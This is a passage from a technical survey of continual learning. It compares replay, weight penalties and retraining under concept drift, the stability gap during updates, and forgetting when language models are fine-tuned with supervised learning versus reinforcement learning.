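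Replay and dark experience replay raise the privacy problem more directly because they store actual records. Developers can instead train a second model to generate artificial examples, but these generators are hard to train well on complex data. EWC and learning without forgetting keep no old examples. EWC stores two extra numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance. Calculating the Fisher information can require a lot of computation. Learning without forgetting requires running the old model on the new data, which usually takes much less computation than training.

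*Hypnos* (2026), a paper on a continual learning system for small devices, notes that replay adds computation for every stored example it uses. A training step that uses as many old examples as new ones takes roughly twice as much computation as one that uses only the new ones. That may still be far less than retraining on five years of sensor data, but it can be too much for a device attached to a machine.

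Full retraining remains the better choice when a company is allowed to keep its data and can finish training before the next update is due. Replaying all the old data amounts to training on everything together, while storing only part of it loses some information but saves space and time. Retraining is especially useful when new classes arrive, because the network then trains on old and new classes together. Developers may still need distillation or an ensemble to keep individual answers consistent.

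If the factory's records show which product each reading comes from, and there are only a few products, a separate model for each is simpler than any of these methods. Updating one model then can't change another's answers, but a new product's model doesn't benefit from what the earlier models learned. Separate models, replay and full retraining all depend on the old labels being right, and a label that was correct when the factory recorded it may be wrong now.

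## When the correct answer changes: revising remembered examples

Suppose a bank treats foreign payments above €5,000 as suspicious, then lowers the limit to €3,000. A foreign payment of €4,000, previously ordinary, is now suspicious. If an updated version of the bank's model still classifies it as ordinary, the model is consistent with the old version but wrong. Methods that keep a model's answers the same across updates make this error more likely.

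The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) separates two kinds of change. In virtual drift, different inputs arrive but the right answer to each stays the same, as when the bank's customers start making more foreign payments. In real drift, the right answer to a given input changes, as it does with the new limit. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) adds mixture drift, in which both happen at once. Some researchers use "concept drift" for all of these, and others use it only for real drift. The change can be abrupt or gradual, and old conditions can return, for example with the seasons.

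After virtual drift, the model may still need an update because it may do badly on inputs that used to be rare. But the labels on the stored examples are still correct, so replaying them doesn't teach the model anything false. After real drift, some of the stored labels are wrong.

### How replay preserves an outdated answer

In the Bosch example, the two-weight maintenance model gave a worn part of product A a score of 1. If the factory relaxes its standard so that a part with the same reading now counts as sound, the correct score becomes 0. Ordinary training on the new label brings the score to 0. Replay trains the model on both the stored 1 and the new 0 for the same reading, so the score settles at 0.5. DER++, which also matches the model's old output, stops at 0.67. Elastic weight consolidation reaches 0.33. Gradient projection prevents any change to product A's score, so it stays at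 1. The methods that protected product A perfectly when its label was fixed now do worse than ordinary training.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, measured this with simulated user preferences. They marked each class in an image dataset as liked or disliked, showed a network one class at a time, and reversed the preference for two classes after every three or four batches. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 relative to a network retrained on everything after each batch.

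| Method | Preferences fixed | Preferences change |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Replay, keeping the oldest examples | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Replay, favouring the newest examples | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Replay from clusters of similar images | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| The same, with relabelling | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Keeping the oldest examples helped a lot while preferences stayed fixed, but did not help once they changed. Favouring new examples helped, but the network then forgot classes it had not seen recently.

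The relabelling method, a reactive subspace buffer, tracks the labels of recent examples in each cluster. If enough of them contradict the cluster's label, the method switches the label and refreshes the cluster with recent examples. It can therefore correct a remembered example only after new labelled examples arrive close to it. If a user's taste changes but the user never rates that kind of image again, the outdated label stays.

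### Replacing the examples of a changed class

Relabelling an old image doesn't help if its label is still right but its class now looks different. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*. Their example is a model that learns to recognise kittens, which later grow into adult cats.

The benchmarks adapt four standard image datasets. A network learns the classes in 5 or 10 successive tasks, and at certain tasks all the earlier classes return with scrambled images but unchanged labels. Scrambling was chosen because it did more damage than blurring, adding noise or rotating the images. On CIFAR-10, two such changes cut the accuracy of ordinary replay from 65.8% to 36.0%, while the strongest blur cut it only to 60.9%. Because the labels stay the same, the benchmarks test severe virtual drift but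 not real drift.

Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR) checks each returning class before training on it:

1. Run a fixed, pre-trained network on the stored examples of the class and on the new ones.
2. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities, which measures how uncertain the network is. Probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33, and 60% and 40% have 0.67.
3. Compare the two collections of entropies with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 80% of stored examples but only 30% of new ones fall below some value, the gap is at least 0.5.
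4. If the gap is too large to be chance, delete every stored example of the class and fill the same places with new labelled ones.

Reservoir sampling, the usual way to manage the store, would replace the old examples far too slowly. If another 5,000 examples arrive after the first 50,000, about 91% of the stored examples remain, regardless of the store's size.

The table compares AMR's final accuracy, averaged over all tasks, with that of ordinary replay and full relearning. Full relearning uses all the available labelled examples of the changed classes.

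| Dataset | Stored examples | Changes | Replay, no change (%) | Replay (%) | AMR (%) | Full relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 2 | 34.4 | 29.3 | 49.3 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1 | 66.2 | 47.6 | 73.9 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 2 | 66.2 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 4 | 22.9 | 11.0 | 24.1 | 22.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 5,000 | 4 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 9.4 |

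AMR roughly matched full relearning with fewer labels and less computation. The saving in labels depends on the size of the store. On CIFAR-10, full relearning needed 5,000 new labels per class, while AMR needed 125 with the small store and 1,250 with the large one. Ashrafee and colleagues write that AMR saves "orders of magnitude", but the large store, which they recommend for large datasets, saves only three-quarters of the labels. With 500 stored examples on TinyImageNet, AMR sometimes lowered accuracy. For example, accuracy after two changes fell from 10.7% to 7.3% when AMR was added to the strong experience replay of Zhuo and colleagues.

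A larger store also made ordinary replay more vulnerable. After two changes on CIFAR-10, it lost 5 points with 500 stored examples and 30 points with 5,000. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a network with a small store forgets the old images anyway, so it adapts more easily.

The comparison with ordinary replay favors AMR, because ordinary replay received no labelled examples of the changed classes. After one change on CIFAR-10, AMR was more accurate than ordinary replay was when nothing had changed, so the new examples must themselves have improved accuracy. A test on CLEAR-10, which contains photographs taken between 2004 and 2014, also suggests this. Switching the earlier classes to photographs from about a decade later lowered the accuracy of three replay methods by only about 1 point each, yet AMR raised their accuracy by 3 to 9 points. A fairer baseline would add the same new examples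 without deleting the old ones.

On CLEAR-10, the entropy test also detected only about half of the changes. Ashrafee and colleagues replaced it with a test that compares the network's internal features, and the new test detected nearly all of them.

Deleting the old examples makes sense in these benchmarks because the change is permanent. If the new data kept including both kittens and adult cats, deleting the stored kitten examples could make the model forget kittens. After real drift, AMR may also delete examples that are still correct. For example, when the bank lowers its limit to €3,000, a stored foreign payment of €8,000 is still correctly labelled suspicious.

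### Using the changed definition

The bank wrote the rule, so it doesn't have to detect its new limit from the data. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, August 2026) uses this kind of known change directly. A company with a written rule may still need a model, because checking the rule can require slow database searches or information that isn't available when a payment arrives.

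The method first compares the old and new definitions piece by piece. It then checks each record's provenance, a log of the conditions and source data that produced its label. The new limit could affect only payments above €3,000 and up to €5,000. Domestic payments in that range keep their labels, because the rule requires a payment to be foreign, whatever the limit. When conditions are joined by "or", a payment that meets an unchanged condition remains suspicious even if another condition changes.

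Records that pass this check keep their labels, and the method applies the new definition to the rest. People label a selection of the cases that a computer can't decide. The model then trains on

error on relabelled records + λ × departure from correct behaviour on a sample of unaffected records

The second term protects old answers, but only where the method has established that they are still valid.

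Lamaakal tested this on simulated mobile payments, census records, network traffic and a citation graph, with invented definitions that changed in controlled ways. The largest dataset had 6.4 million records. The table shows averages across five kinds of change, such as a new threshold or an added condition.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Past records reprocessed (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
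| Old model, unchanged | 82.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Replay | 89.2 | 17.5 | 325 |
| Recheck random records | 88.8 | 14.7 | 210 |
| Recheck the model's most uncertain records | 90.1 | 14.7 | 226 |
| Provenance-guided repair | 92.3 | 14.7 | 179 |
| Repair, given the exact affected records | 92.6 | 10.8 | 154 |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8 | 100 | 993 |

Repair came within half a percentage point of full retraining in less than a fifth of the time. Choosing the right records mattered more than how the model was updated, since full retraining after the same selection gave 92.1%.

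Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Lamaakal reports that selection by provenance found 94.6% of the affected records and random selection found 71.1%, but a random 14.7% of records should contain only about 14.7% of the affected ones. In a test where an earlier definition returned, full retraining scored 84.8%, compared with 91.4% the first time, although the same definition should have produced much the same model. The accuracy comparisons are plausible but need replication.

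In further tests, the method was more than eight times as fast as full retraining when a change affected 5% of records, less than twice as fast in several cases at 70%, and about as fast at 90%. Accuracy fell when λ was too high because the model then adapted poorly to the new definition. Missing provenance means either rechecking many more records or missing some affected ones. When 80% of the candidate records required human judgment, the F1 score averaged over classes rose from 82.5% with four human labels to 88.4% with 64.

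### Counting flips when labels change

Developers should score both versions of a model against the label that is valid when the query is made. Suppose 1,000 payments are each either ordinary or suspicious, and a new definition changes the right answer for 100 of them. By the old labels, the old version was right on 900 payments, including 90 of the 100 whose labels changed. The new version gives the newly correct answer on 85 of those 100, including the 10 where the old version already gave it. On the other 900 payments, the new version corrects 40 of the old version's errors and makes 20 new ones.

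| | Outdated labels | Current labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 900 | 820 |
| New version right | 845 | 915 |
| Positive flips | 40 | 115 |
| Negative flips | 95 | 20 |

With outdated labels, accuracy appears to fall by 5.5 points, with a negative flip rate of 9.5%. With current labels, accuracy rises by 9.5 points and the negative flip rate is 2%. The 75 additional negative flips counted under the outdated labels are all necessary corrections.

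Outdated labels can also hide real losses. If the new version had given the outdated answer on the 10 payments that the old version got right by luck, scoring against the old labels would have counted those 10 new errors as improvements.

Training needs the same care. If developers use outdated labels to judge the old version's answers, focal distillation gives extra weight to the answers that most need to change.

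Even with current labels, the negative flip rate doesn't measure failure to adapt. It would be zero for the unchanged old version, even though that version's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 82%. Developers can report results separately for the inputs whose labels changed. In the example, the new version still gives the outdated answer on 15 of those 100 inputs, while the old version does so on 90.

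### When nothing signals the change

Often no one announces a new rule. For example, fraudsters change their methods, and the bank learns only later which payments were fraudulent. Solozobov (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) note in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* that most published methods for detecting such changes need the correct labels immediately.

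Solozobov tested four monitors that work without labels, using 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. The monitors track the inputs, the model's scores, its uncertainty and its confidence. When only the correct answers changed, all four readings stayed exactly the same, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs whatever the correct answers are. Any monitor that uses only a fixed model's inputs and outputs would miss such a change.

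Such monitors can detect real drift only when the inputs change too, and even then they can't show whether the right answers have changed. They can also raise needless alarms. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test detected a highly significant change in the data, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

*Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes a compromise in which developers obtain correct labels for only part of the data. If the right answer has changed for 2% of inputs, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But one surprising label could be a labelling mistake, so developers would need a larger sample before revising the stored examples. Paying for more labels doesn't help when outcomes take months to be known, as with a loan that has not yet come due. Until then, an outdated model can give exactly the same answers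 as one that is still right.

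## The stability gap: temporary forgetting during an update

Researchers usually judge an update by comparing the model before and after training. During training, the weights change hundreds or thousands of times, and the model can lose old abilities and regain them before anyone tests it. The two-weight maintenance model did this when training alternated between two products. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) found the same pattern in deep networks in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* and named it the stability gap.

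### Testing after every step

De Lange and colleagues tested their networks after every training step, which is one adjustment of the weights using a small batch of examples. Most of their networks used replay. They chose the training settings that gave the highest final accuracy, so poor tuning did not cause the accuracy drops they found.

They defined two measures. Minimum accuracy takes the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any step after the network finished learning it, and averages these values over the tasks. Worst-case accuracy also includes the newest task. If the network has seen k tasks, it is

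(1/k) × current accuracy on the newest task + (1 − 1/k) × minimum accuracy

Suppose a network has learned three tasks. Its accuracy fell as low as 20% on the first and 40% on the second, and is now 90% on the third. Minimum accuracy is 30% and worst-case accuracy is 50%. If accuracy on the first two tasks has since recovered to 70% and 80%, the final average is 80%, which doesn't show the earlier drop.

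On Split-MiniImagenet, which divides photographs in 100 classes into 20 successive tasks, final average accuracy was 32.9%, minimum accuracy was 0.5% and worst-case accuracy was 4.1%. These figures imply that at the end of training the network was right on roughly 70% of the newest task's images and 31% of the earlier ones, but that its accuracy on a typical earlier task had fallen close to zero at some point. The low points may have come at different times, so the network may never have failed on all the earlier tasks at once. Much of the loss remained at the end of training, when accuracy on earlier tasks was 32.3 points lower than just after the network had learned them.

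Testing less often can hide the drop. The table shows the minimum accuracy that De Lange and colleagues measured on four benchmarks. Mini-DomainNet keeps the same classes but changes the style of the images, for example from paintings to sketches.

| Steps between tests | Split-MNIST (%) | Split-CIFAR-10 (%) | Split-MiniImagenet (%) | Mini-DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
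| 10 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 91.3 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 16.5 |

On the handwritten digits of Split-MNIST, testing every 100 steps missed almost the whole drop. On Split-CIFAR-10, it missed a fall to zero accuracy on one task in two of five runs. Sparse testing still detected very low accuracy on the two harder sets of photographs, where looking only at the final average would miss more than testing infrequently.

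The lowest of thousands of measurements partly reflects bad luck in the choice of test examples, but this effect was small here. On Split-MNIST, minimum accuracy was 72.3% with the full test set, 73.0% with 1,000 examples per task and 69.4% with 100.

### Why old answers suffer first

De Lange and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the gradient, which determines each change to the weights, into two parts:

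gradient = α × pull to learn the new task + (1 − α) × pull to preserve the old ones

When training on a new task begins, the network's error on that task is high, so the gradient from the new data is large. The gradient from replayed examples is close to zero because the network still solves the old tasks. The first updates therefore worsen performance on the old tasks. This raises the error on the replayed examples, and their gradient then moves the weights back, so replay preserves old knowledge partly by making the network relearn it.

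The two-weight model behaves this way even when every step uses both products. Training starts at (0.5, 0.5), where the score for the worn part of product A is already 1, so the replayed reading has no effect on the first step. With a step size of 0.1, product B's reading lowers the first weight to 0.45 and product A's score to 0.95. The score falls to a low of about 0.86 after eight steps, returns to 0.95 at step 39, and then approaches 1.

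Distillation and weight penalties have the same weakness. Before the first step, the new model's outputs and weights are identical to the old model's, so a penalty on any difference has no effect on that step. De Lange and colleagues found the gap with learning without forgetting and elastic weight consolidation too. The gap was larger with Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) than with replay. This explanation fits GEM less well, because GEM alters any step that would raise the error on stored examples and can therefore block a harmful step even when the error on old examples is tiny. De Lange and colleagues leave this case partly unexplained.

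If the pressure to learn a new task causes the temporary forgetting, less familiar tasks should cause larger drops in accuracy. De Lange and colleagues tested this with three tasks that used the same handwritten digits, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 percentage points, but minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

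### Missing data and changed data

The gap could arise because a small store of old examples represents the old tasks imperfectly. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) tested this by keeping all the old data and training on every task seen so far. The table compares keeping all the old data with storing 100 examples per class, or 100 per class for each task where classes repeat across tasks.

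| Benchmark | Small store: minimum / final (%) | All data: minimum / final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 83.1 / 91.9 | 86.7 / 97.5 |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 33.2 / 48.6 | 42.9 / 52.4 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 12.4 / 22.8 | 22.5 / 32.2 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 8.6 / 16.9 | 16.5 / 28.1 |

Better replay makes the final model more accurate, but it doesn't remove the temporary loss. Keeping all the earlier data raised both the final average accuracy and the minimum accuracy on every benchmark, but the average distance between them fell only from 10.7 to 10.4 points. That distance is a rough measure of the gap, because the final average includes the newest task and the minimum does not. Hess and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the first task at every step, which shows the drops directly.

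The gap doesn't always appear. Hess and colleagues saw no clear gap on the photograph benchmarks when they trained on the new data in a single pass with a lower learning rate. But De Lange and colleagues found large drops with a single pass, so the size of the steps probably matters more than the number of passes.

Temporary forgetting can also occur without a shift in the data. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) divided image datasets into chunks with the same mix of classes and trained networks on one chunk at a time, never returning to earlier ones. Test accuracy dropped suddenly at the start of new chunks in five of their six experiments. In the sixth, plain training on CIFAR-10, ordinary fluctuations may have hidden any drop. Lee and Storkey suggest that the network fits each chunk too closely, so the next one produces large errors and large changes to the weights.

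Chunking also lowers accuracy lastingly. On CIFAR-100, a network trained on everything at once reached 73.7% accuracy. DER++, the replay method that also matches stored outputs, reached 63.4% with ten similar chunks and 53.0% when each chunk contained different classes. Splitting up the data therefore accounted for half of the total drop. Developers who update a model on each month's data can expect some forgetting even if the months are alike.

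Lee and Storkey removed the distribution shift between tasks, and Hess and colleagues removed the limit on old data, but neither study removed both. *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap* (2024) kept all the old data and drew every task from the same distribution, and the gap still appeared.

### The route between two good models

Hess and colleagues conclude that researchers should change both the goal of training and how training reaches it. In the two-weight model, gradient projection moved the weights in a straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), and product A's score stayed at 1 throughout. Replay with ordinary gradient descent reached the same point along a curve, and the score dipped on the way.

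In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven looked for such lines in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. They trained programs to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. Each run had three tasks with the same physics and rewards. The tasks differed only in the rotation or reflection the researchers used to scramble the program's four measurements of the cart and pole. The researchers also told the program which task it was doing.

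Pusch and colleagues tested four learning algorithms, DQN, DDPG, SAC and SAC-D, with 50 random seeds each. The algorithms kept practising all the tasks they had met, in equal proportions. The researchers tested performance every 15 steps during the first 30,000 steps of each task. For all four algorithms, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one task switch, then recovered partly or completely. The drops remained when the researchers kept the stored experience and the optimizer's internal state across switches instead of resetting them.

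They then took the weights saved at the end of each task and tested models at points along the straight lines between them. For SAC and SAC-D, average performance on the first task stayed close to that of the saved models, although it had dropped sharply during training. These two cases are good evidence that the path the weights took during training caused the loss. For DQN and DDPG, performance also fell along the straight lines. A curved path might still have avoided the drop, but they didn't look for one.

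Knowing that a safe line exists doesn't give developers a way to follow it, because the researchers could draw the line only after training had reached its far end.

### When users are exposed

Users don't encounter the stability gap if developers finish training and testing a model before releasing it. They keep using the old version until the new one is ready, so any forgetting they notice is what remained after training. If a system instead answers from the same weights it is training, its users are exposed to the temporary forgetting too. When its accuracy on 1,000 familiar inputs falls from 90% to 70%, at least 200 correct answers have become wrong, even if the system gets them all right again an hour later.

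The simplest protection is to train a copy while the old version keeps answering. This takes more memory and delays users' access to the new knowledge. Developers also have to test the copy to decide when to release it, because a copy released on a fixed schedule could be at its lowest performance. De Lange and colleagues suggest running the tests on separate hardware, using snapshots of the model, so that training doesn't have to wait. They also warn that someone who controls the incoming data could deliberately cause sudden shifts to make the model fail temporarily.

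Testing a model early in an update can mislead developers even if nobody is using the model yet. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) tracked language models of several sizes as they trained further on medical text. Their performance on medical tasks fell before it rose, although they got steadily better at predicting medical Wikipedia articles. A team that tested only at the start would have concluded that the new data were harmful.

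The gap also wastes computation, since the model has to relearn what it lost. *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* describes the gap as a major obstacle to replacing periodic full retraining with updates that need less computation, and reports a method that greatly reduces the gap.

### Attempts to reduce it

Hess and colleagues tried GEM's rule for altering gradient steps while training on old and new examples together. On rotated digits with a small store of old examples, this raised minimum accuracy from 83.1% to 84.1% and final accuracy from 91.9% to 93.7%. On Domain CIFAR-100, it cut minimum accuracy from 33.2% to 7.2%. A version of the rule that needs less computation made almost no difference on any benchmark.

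The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into steps, has a clearer effect. Many optimizers use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, so the weights keep moving in a direction that has become harmful. Adding a typical momentum of 0.9 to the two-weight model lowers product A's worst score from 0.86 to 0.71. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) compared optimizers while keeping all the old data. Adam, a widely used optimizer, combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. Each cell in the table below gives minimum and final accuracy.

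| Benchmark | Plain gradient descent (%) | With momentum (%) | Adam (%) | Variable gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 95.9 / 99.0 | 72.5 / 99.0 | 71.0 / 99.1 | 97.6 / 99.0 |
| Split-CIFAR-10 | 68.7 / 89.5 | 52.8 / 89.4 | 63.5 / 90.3 | 79.5 / 90.6 |
| Split mini-ImageNet | 28.3 / 43.0 | 26.8 / 46.8 | 28.3 / 47.2 | 33.2 / 48.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 89.1 / 94.1 | 84.3 / 95.3 | 87.2 / 95.8 | 90.0 / 94.9 |
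| Domain CIFAR-100 | 49.1 / 65.5 | 51.4 / 67.2 | 51.6 / 69.2 | 53.4 / 68.7 |

Dropping momentum removed most of the gap on Split-MNIST without reducing final accuracy. On the two hardest benchmarks, it reduced the gap little or not at all, and final accuracy was lower.

Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues propose variable gain, a method that multiplies the network's weights by a factor that rises when the network is uncertain, as it is when a new task begins, and then decays. A higher factor makes each step larger, which should worsen the drop in accuracy, but they argue that it also makes the error less sensitive to each change in the multiplied weights. When they used the uncertainty signal only to enlarge the steps, the average drop was the largest of all the variants they tried, which supports their argument. The full method had the highest minimum accuracy on all five benchmarks, but a gap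 of about 15 points remained on the two hardest.

Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, traced much of the problem to the last layer, which turns a network's internal features into scores for each class. At test time, they replaced this layer with a nearest-mean classifier, which averages the features of each class's available examples and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, with 2,000 stored images, minimum accuracy rose from 11.9% to 29.4% and final accuracy from 25.5% to 35.2%. The largest drop on an earlier task shrank from 54% of its starting accuracy to 24%. The features had evidently degraded less than the last layer. But they tested only after each full pass through the training data, about every 80 to 95 steps here, so they may have missed the deepest part of the drop.

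Another approach limits how far the weights can move. *STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) sets a maximum distance from the old weights and adds a penalty that grows while the weights are beyond that distance and fades once they return. The penalty can't prevent the first harmful steps, because it only grows after the weights have moved too far, but it can stop the weights from moving much further.

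The test used 100 successive image tasks and trained a small set of added weights while the main network stayed fixed. Final accuracy was 0.7% with Adam and 73.1% with STABLE, compared with 79.9% for training on all the tasks together. Clearing Adam's memory of past gradients at each task switch did not help (0.8%), and a fixed penalty, even after tuning, did worse than the adjustable one. The main results compare accuracy at the ends of tasks, so they are strong evidence that STABLE reduces lasting forgetting, but they don't show how low accuracy fell during each task.

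## Fine-tuned language models: which training methods forget less

Fine-tuning a language model for a new job can damage abilities it already has, and the amount of damage depends heavily on the training method. One of the two main methods is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with good answers, often written by experts or a stronger model, and train the model to imitate those answers by making it more likely to produce the same text.

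In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. "On-policy" means the answers come from the current version of the model, so the training data change as the model learns. A common algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, it raises the probability of those two and lowers the probability of the other six.

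### Forgetting at equal new-task performance

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, an open language model. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions, or choosing the right software tool for a request. They measured forgetting with six unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

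A lightly trained model forgets little because it also learns little, so comparing one run of each method would be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained dozens of models with each method under different settings, then compared the best old-task scores at each level of new-task performance. As performance on the new task improved, old-task scores stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed the same trade-off when trained on the chemistry task with supervised fine-tuning.

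They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on questions from the new task. For the language models, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. If this holds generally, it would be useful because developers can't test every ability a language model has, but they always have questions from the new task.

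### Why a model's own answers keep it close to the start

Many questions have several acceptable answers, and fine-tuning can lead to any of them. Suppose a model gives answer A 45% of the time, B 5% and C 50%, and only A and B are correct. If reinforcement learning keeps only the correct answers from a large sample, nine in ten of them will be A. Training on these moves the model towards 90% A and 10% B, and the divergence from this new distribution to the old one is 0.69. If a supervised dataset contains only B, the model moves towards 100% B, which is just as accurate, but the divergence is 3.0.

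Removing a distribution's incorrect answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest always gives the closest fully correct distribution in this sense. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest perfect solution the model can represent. The proof relies on assumptions about the set of possible models, which neural networks don't generally meet. It also uses the divergence from the new model to the old, but the divergence from the old model to the new is the best predictor of forgetting.

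They tested the idea on a network small enough to train to completion many times. They first trained it on two tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with pictures of clothing, using 500 images for each. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In the digit task, any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit. One supervised dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

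Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting plotted against divergence followed a single curve that accounted for 96% of the variation. Divergence measured in the opposite direction accounted for 93%. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, even when each weight's change was scaled by its importance to the old task, as in elastic weight consolidation.

Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the correct labelling closest to the original network's answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results. In this experiment, the training algorithm affected forgetting only through the answers the network ended up giving.

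Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning because it pushes the model away from wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own answers, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. Reinforcing only the model's own correct answers gave results similar to GRPO. Training on fixed answers from elsewhere gave results similar to supervised fine-tuning, even when wrong answers were included as examples to avoid. The source of the answers therefore explains the difference better than the use of wrong ones.

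### A second study and a weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the model's own answers. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a puzzle that combines given numbers to reach a target. A Llama model with 70 billion weights generated the answers for supervised fine-tuning. The table shows each model's gain on the task it was trained on and its average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

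| Model and new task | Supervised: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On instruction following, supervised fine-tuning also learned more, which may explain some of its forgetting. On Countdown, it learned less and still forgot far more, so extra learning can't explain that result. Developers often add a penalty during reinforcement learning for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, usually learned less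 than GRPO but also forgot little.

The two studies differ on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and the average loss on other tasks, using two small models. But this figure combines three tasks with very different divergences. When the Llama model was trained with GRPO, the divergence was 4.1 on general knowledge and 70.6 on Countdown, with almost no forgetting in either case. If the correlation is calculated for each task separately, using the same results, it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two.

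Those higher figures are based on six runs per task and mostly reflect the gap between GRPO and the other methods. GRPO always had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. Divergence did not reliably predict which of two kinds of supervised fine-tuning would forget less. One kind used the large Llama model's answers, and the other used correct answers that the original model had generated before training. In four of six comparisons, the run with the higher divergence forgot less. KL divergence seems useful for telling a mild update from a drastic one on the same task, but not for ranking two drastic updates or for setting one safe limit across tasks.

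The second kind of supervised fine-tuning also raises a problem for the theory in *RL's Razor*. The original model's correct answers are samples from the closest fully correct distribution, so training on them should cause little forgetting. But the two small models lost 14 to 35 points on general knowledge and 20 to 25 on Countdown. One possible explanation is that each model saw only a few sampled answers to each question, twice each, and moved away from the original model by learning those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from.

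### When each account holds

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the two methods reduce divergence in different directions. Supervised fine-tuning reduces the divergence from the target to the model, which is large if the model gives a low probability to any answer in the data. Reinforcement learning reduces the divergence from the model to the target, which is large if the model gives answers that are improbable under the target.

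Chen and colleagues illustrated this by drawing a model's behaviour as a probability curve with humps. If the model starts with a single hump over its old behaviour, reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than supervised fine-tuning, because it moves the whole hump to the new task. If the model starts with two humps, one over the old behaviour and one near the new task, reinforcement learning can shift the second and leave the first alone, while supervised fine-tuning takes probability from the old hump to cover the new target. They consider the second picture closer to a real language model, which already has many kinds of behaviour.

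*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) works out the mathematics of the two-hump picture and distinguishes two ways to forget. The model can stop using its old behaviour, or it can keep using it while the behaviour drifts.

Let β be the share of probability the model gives to the old behaviour. If old and new behaviour don't overlap, and supervised fine-tuning uses only new data, its error is

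log(1/(1 − β)) + mismatch with the new behaviour

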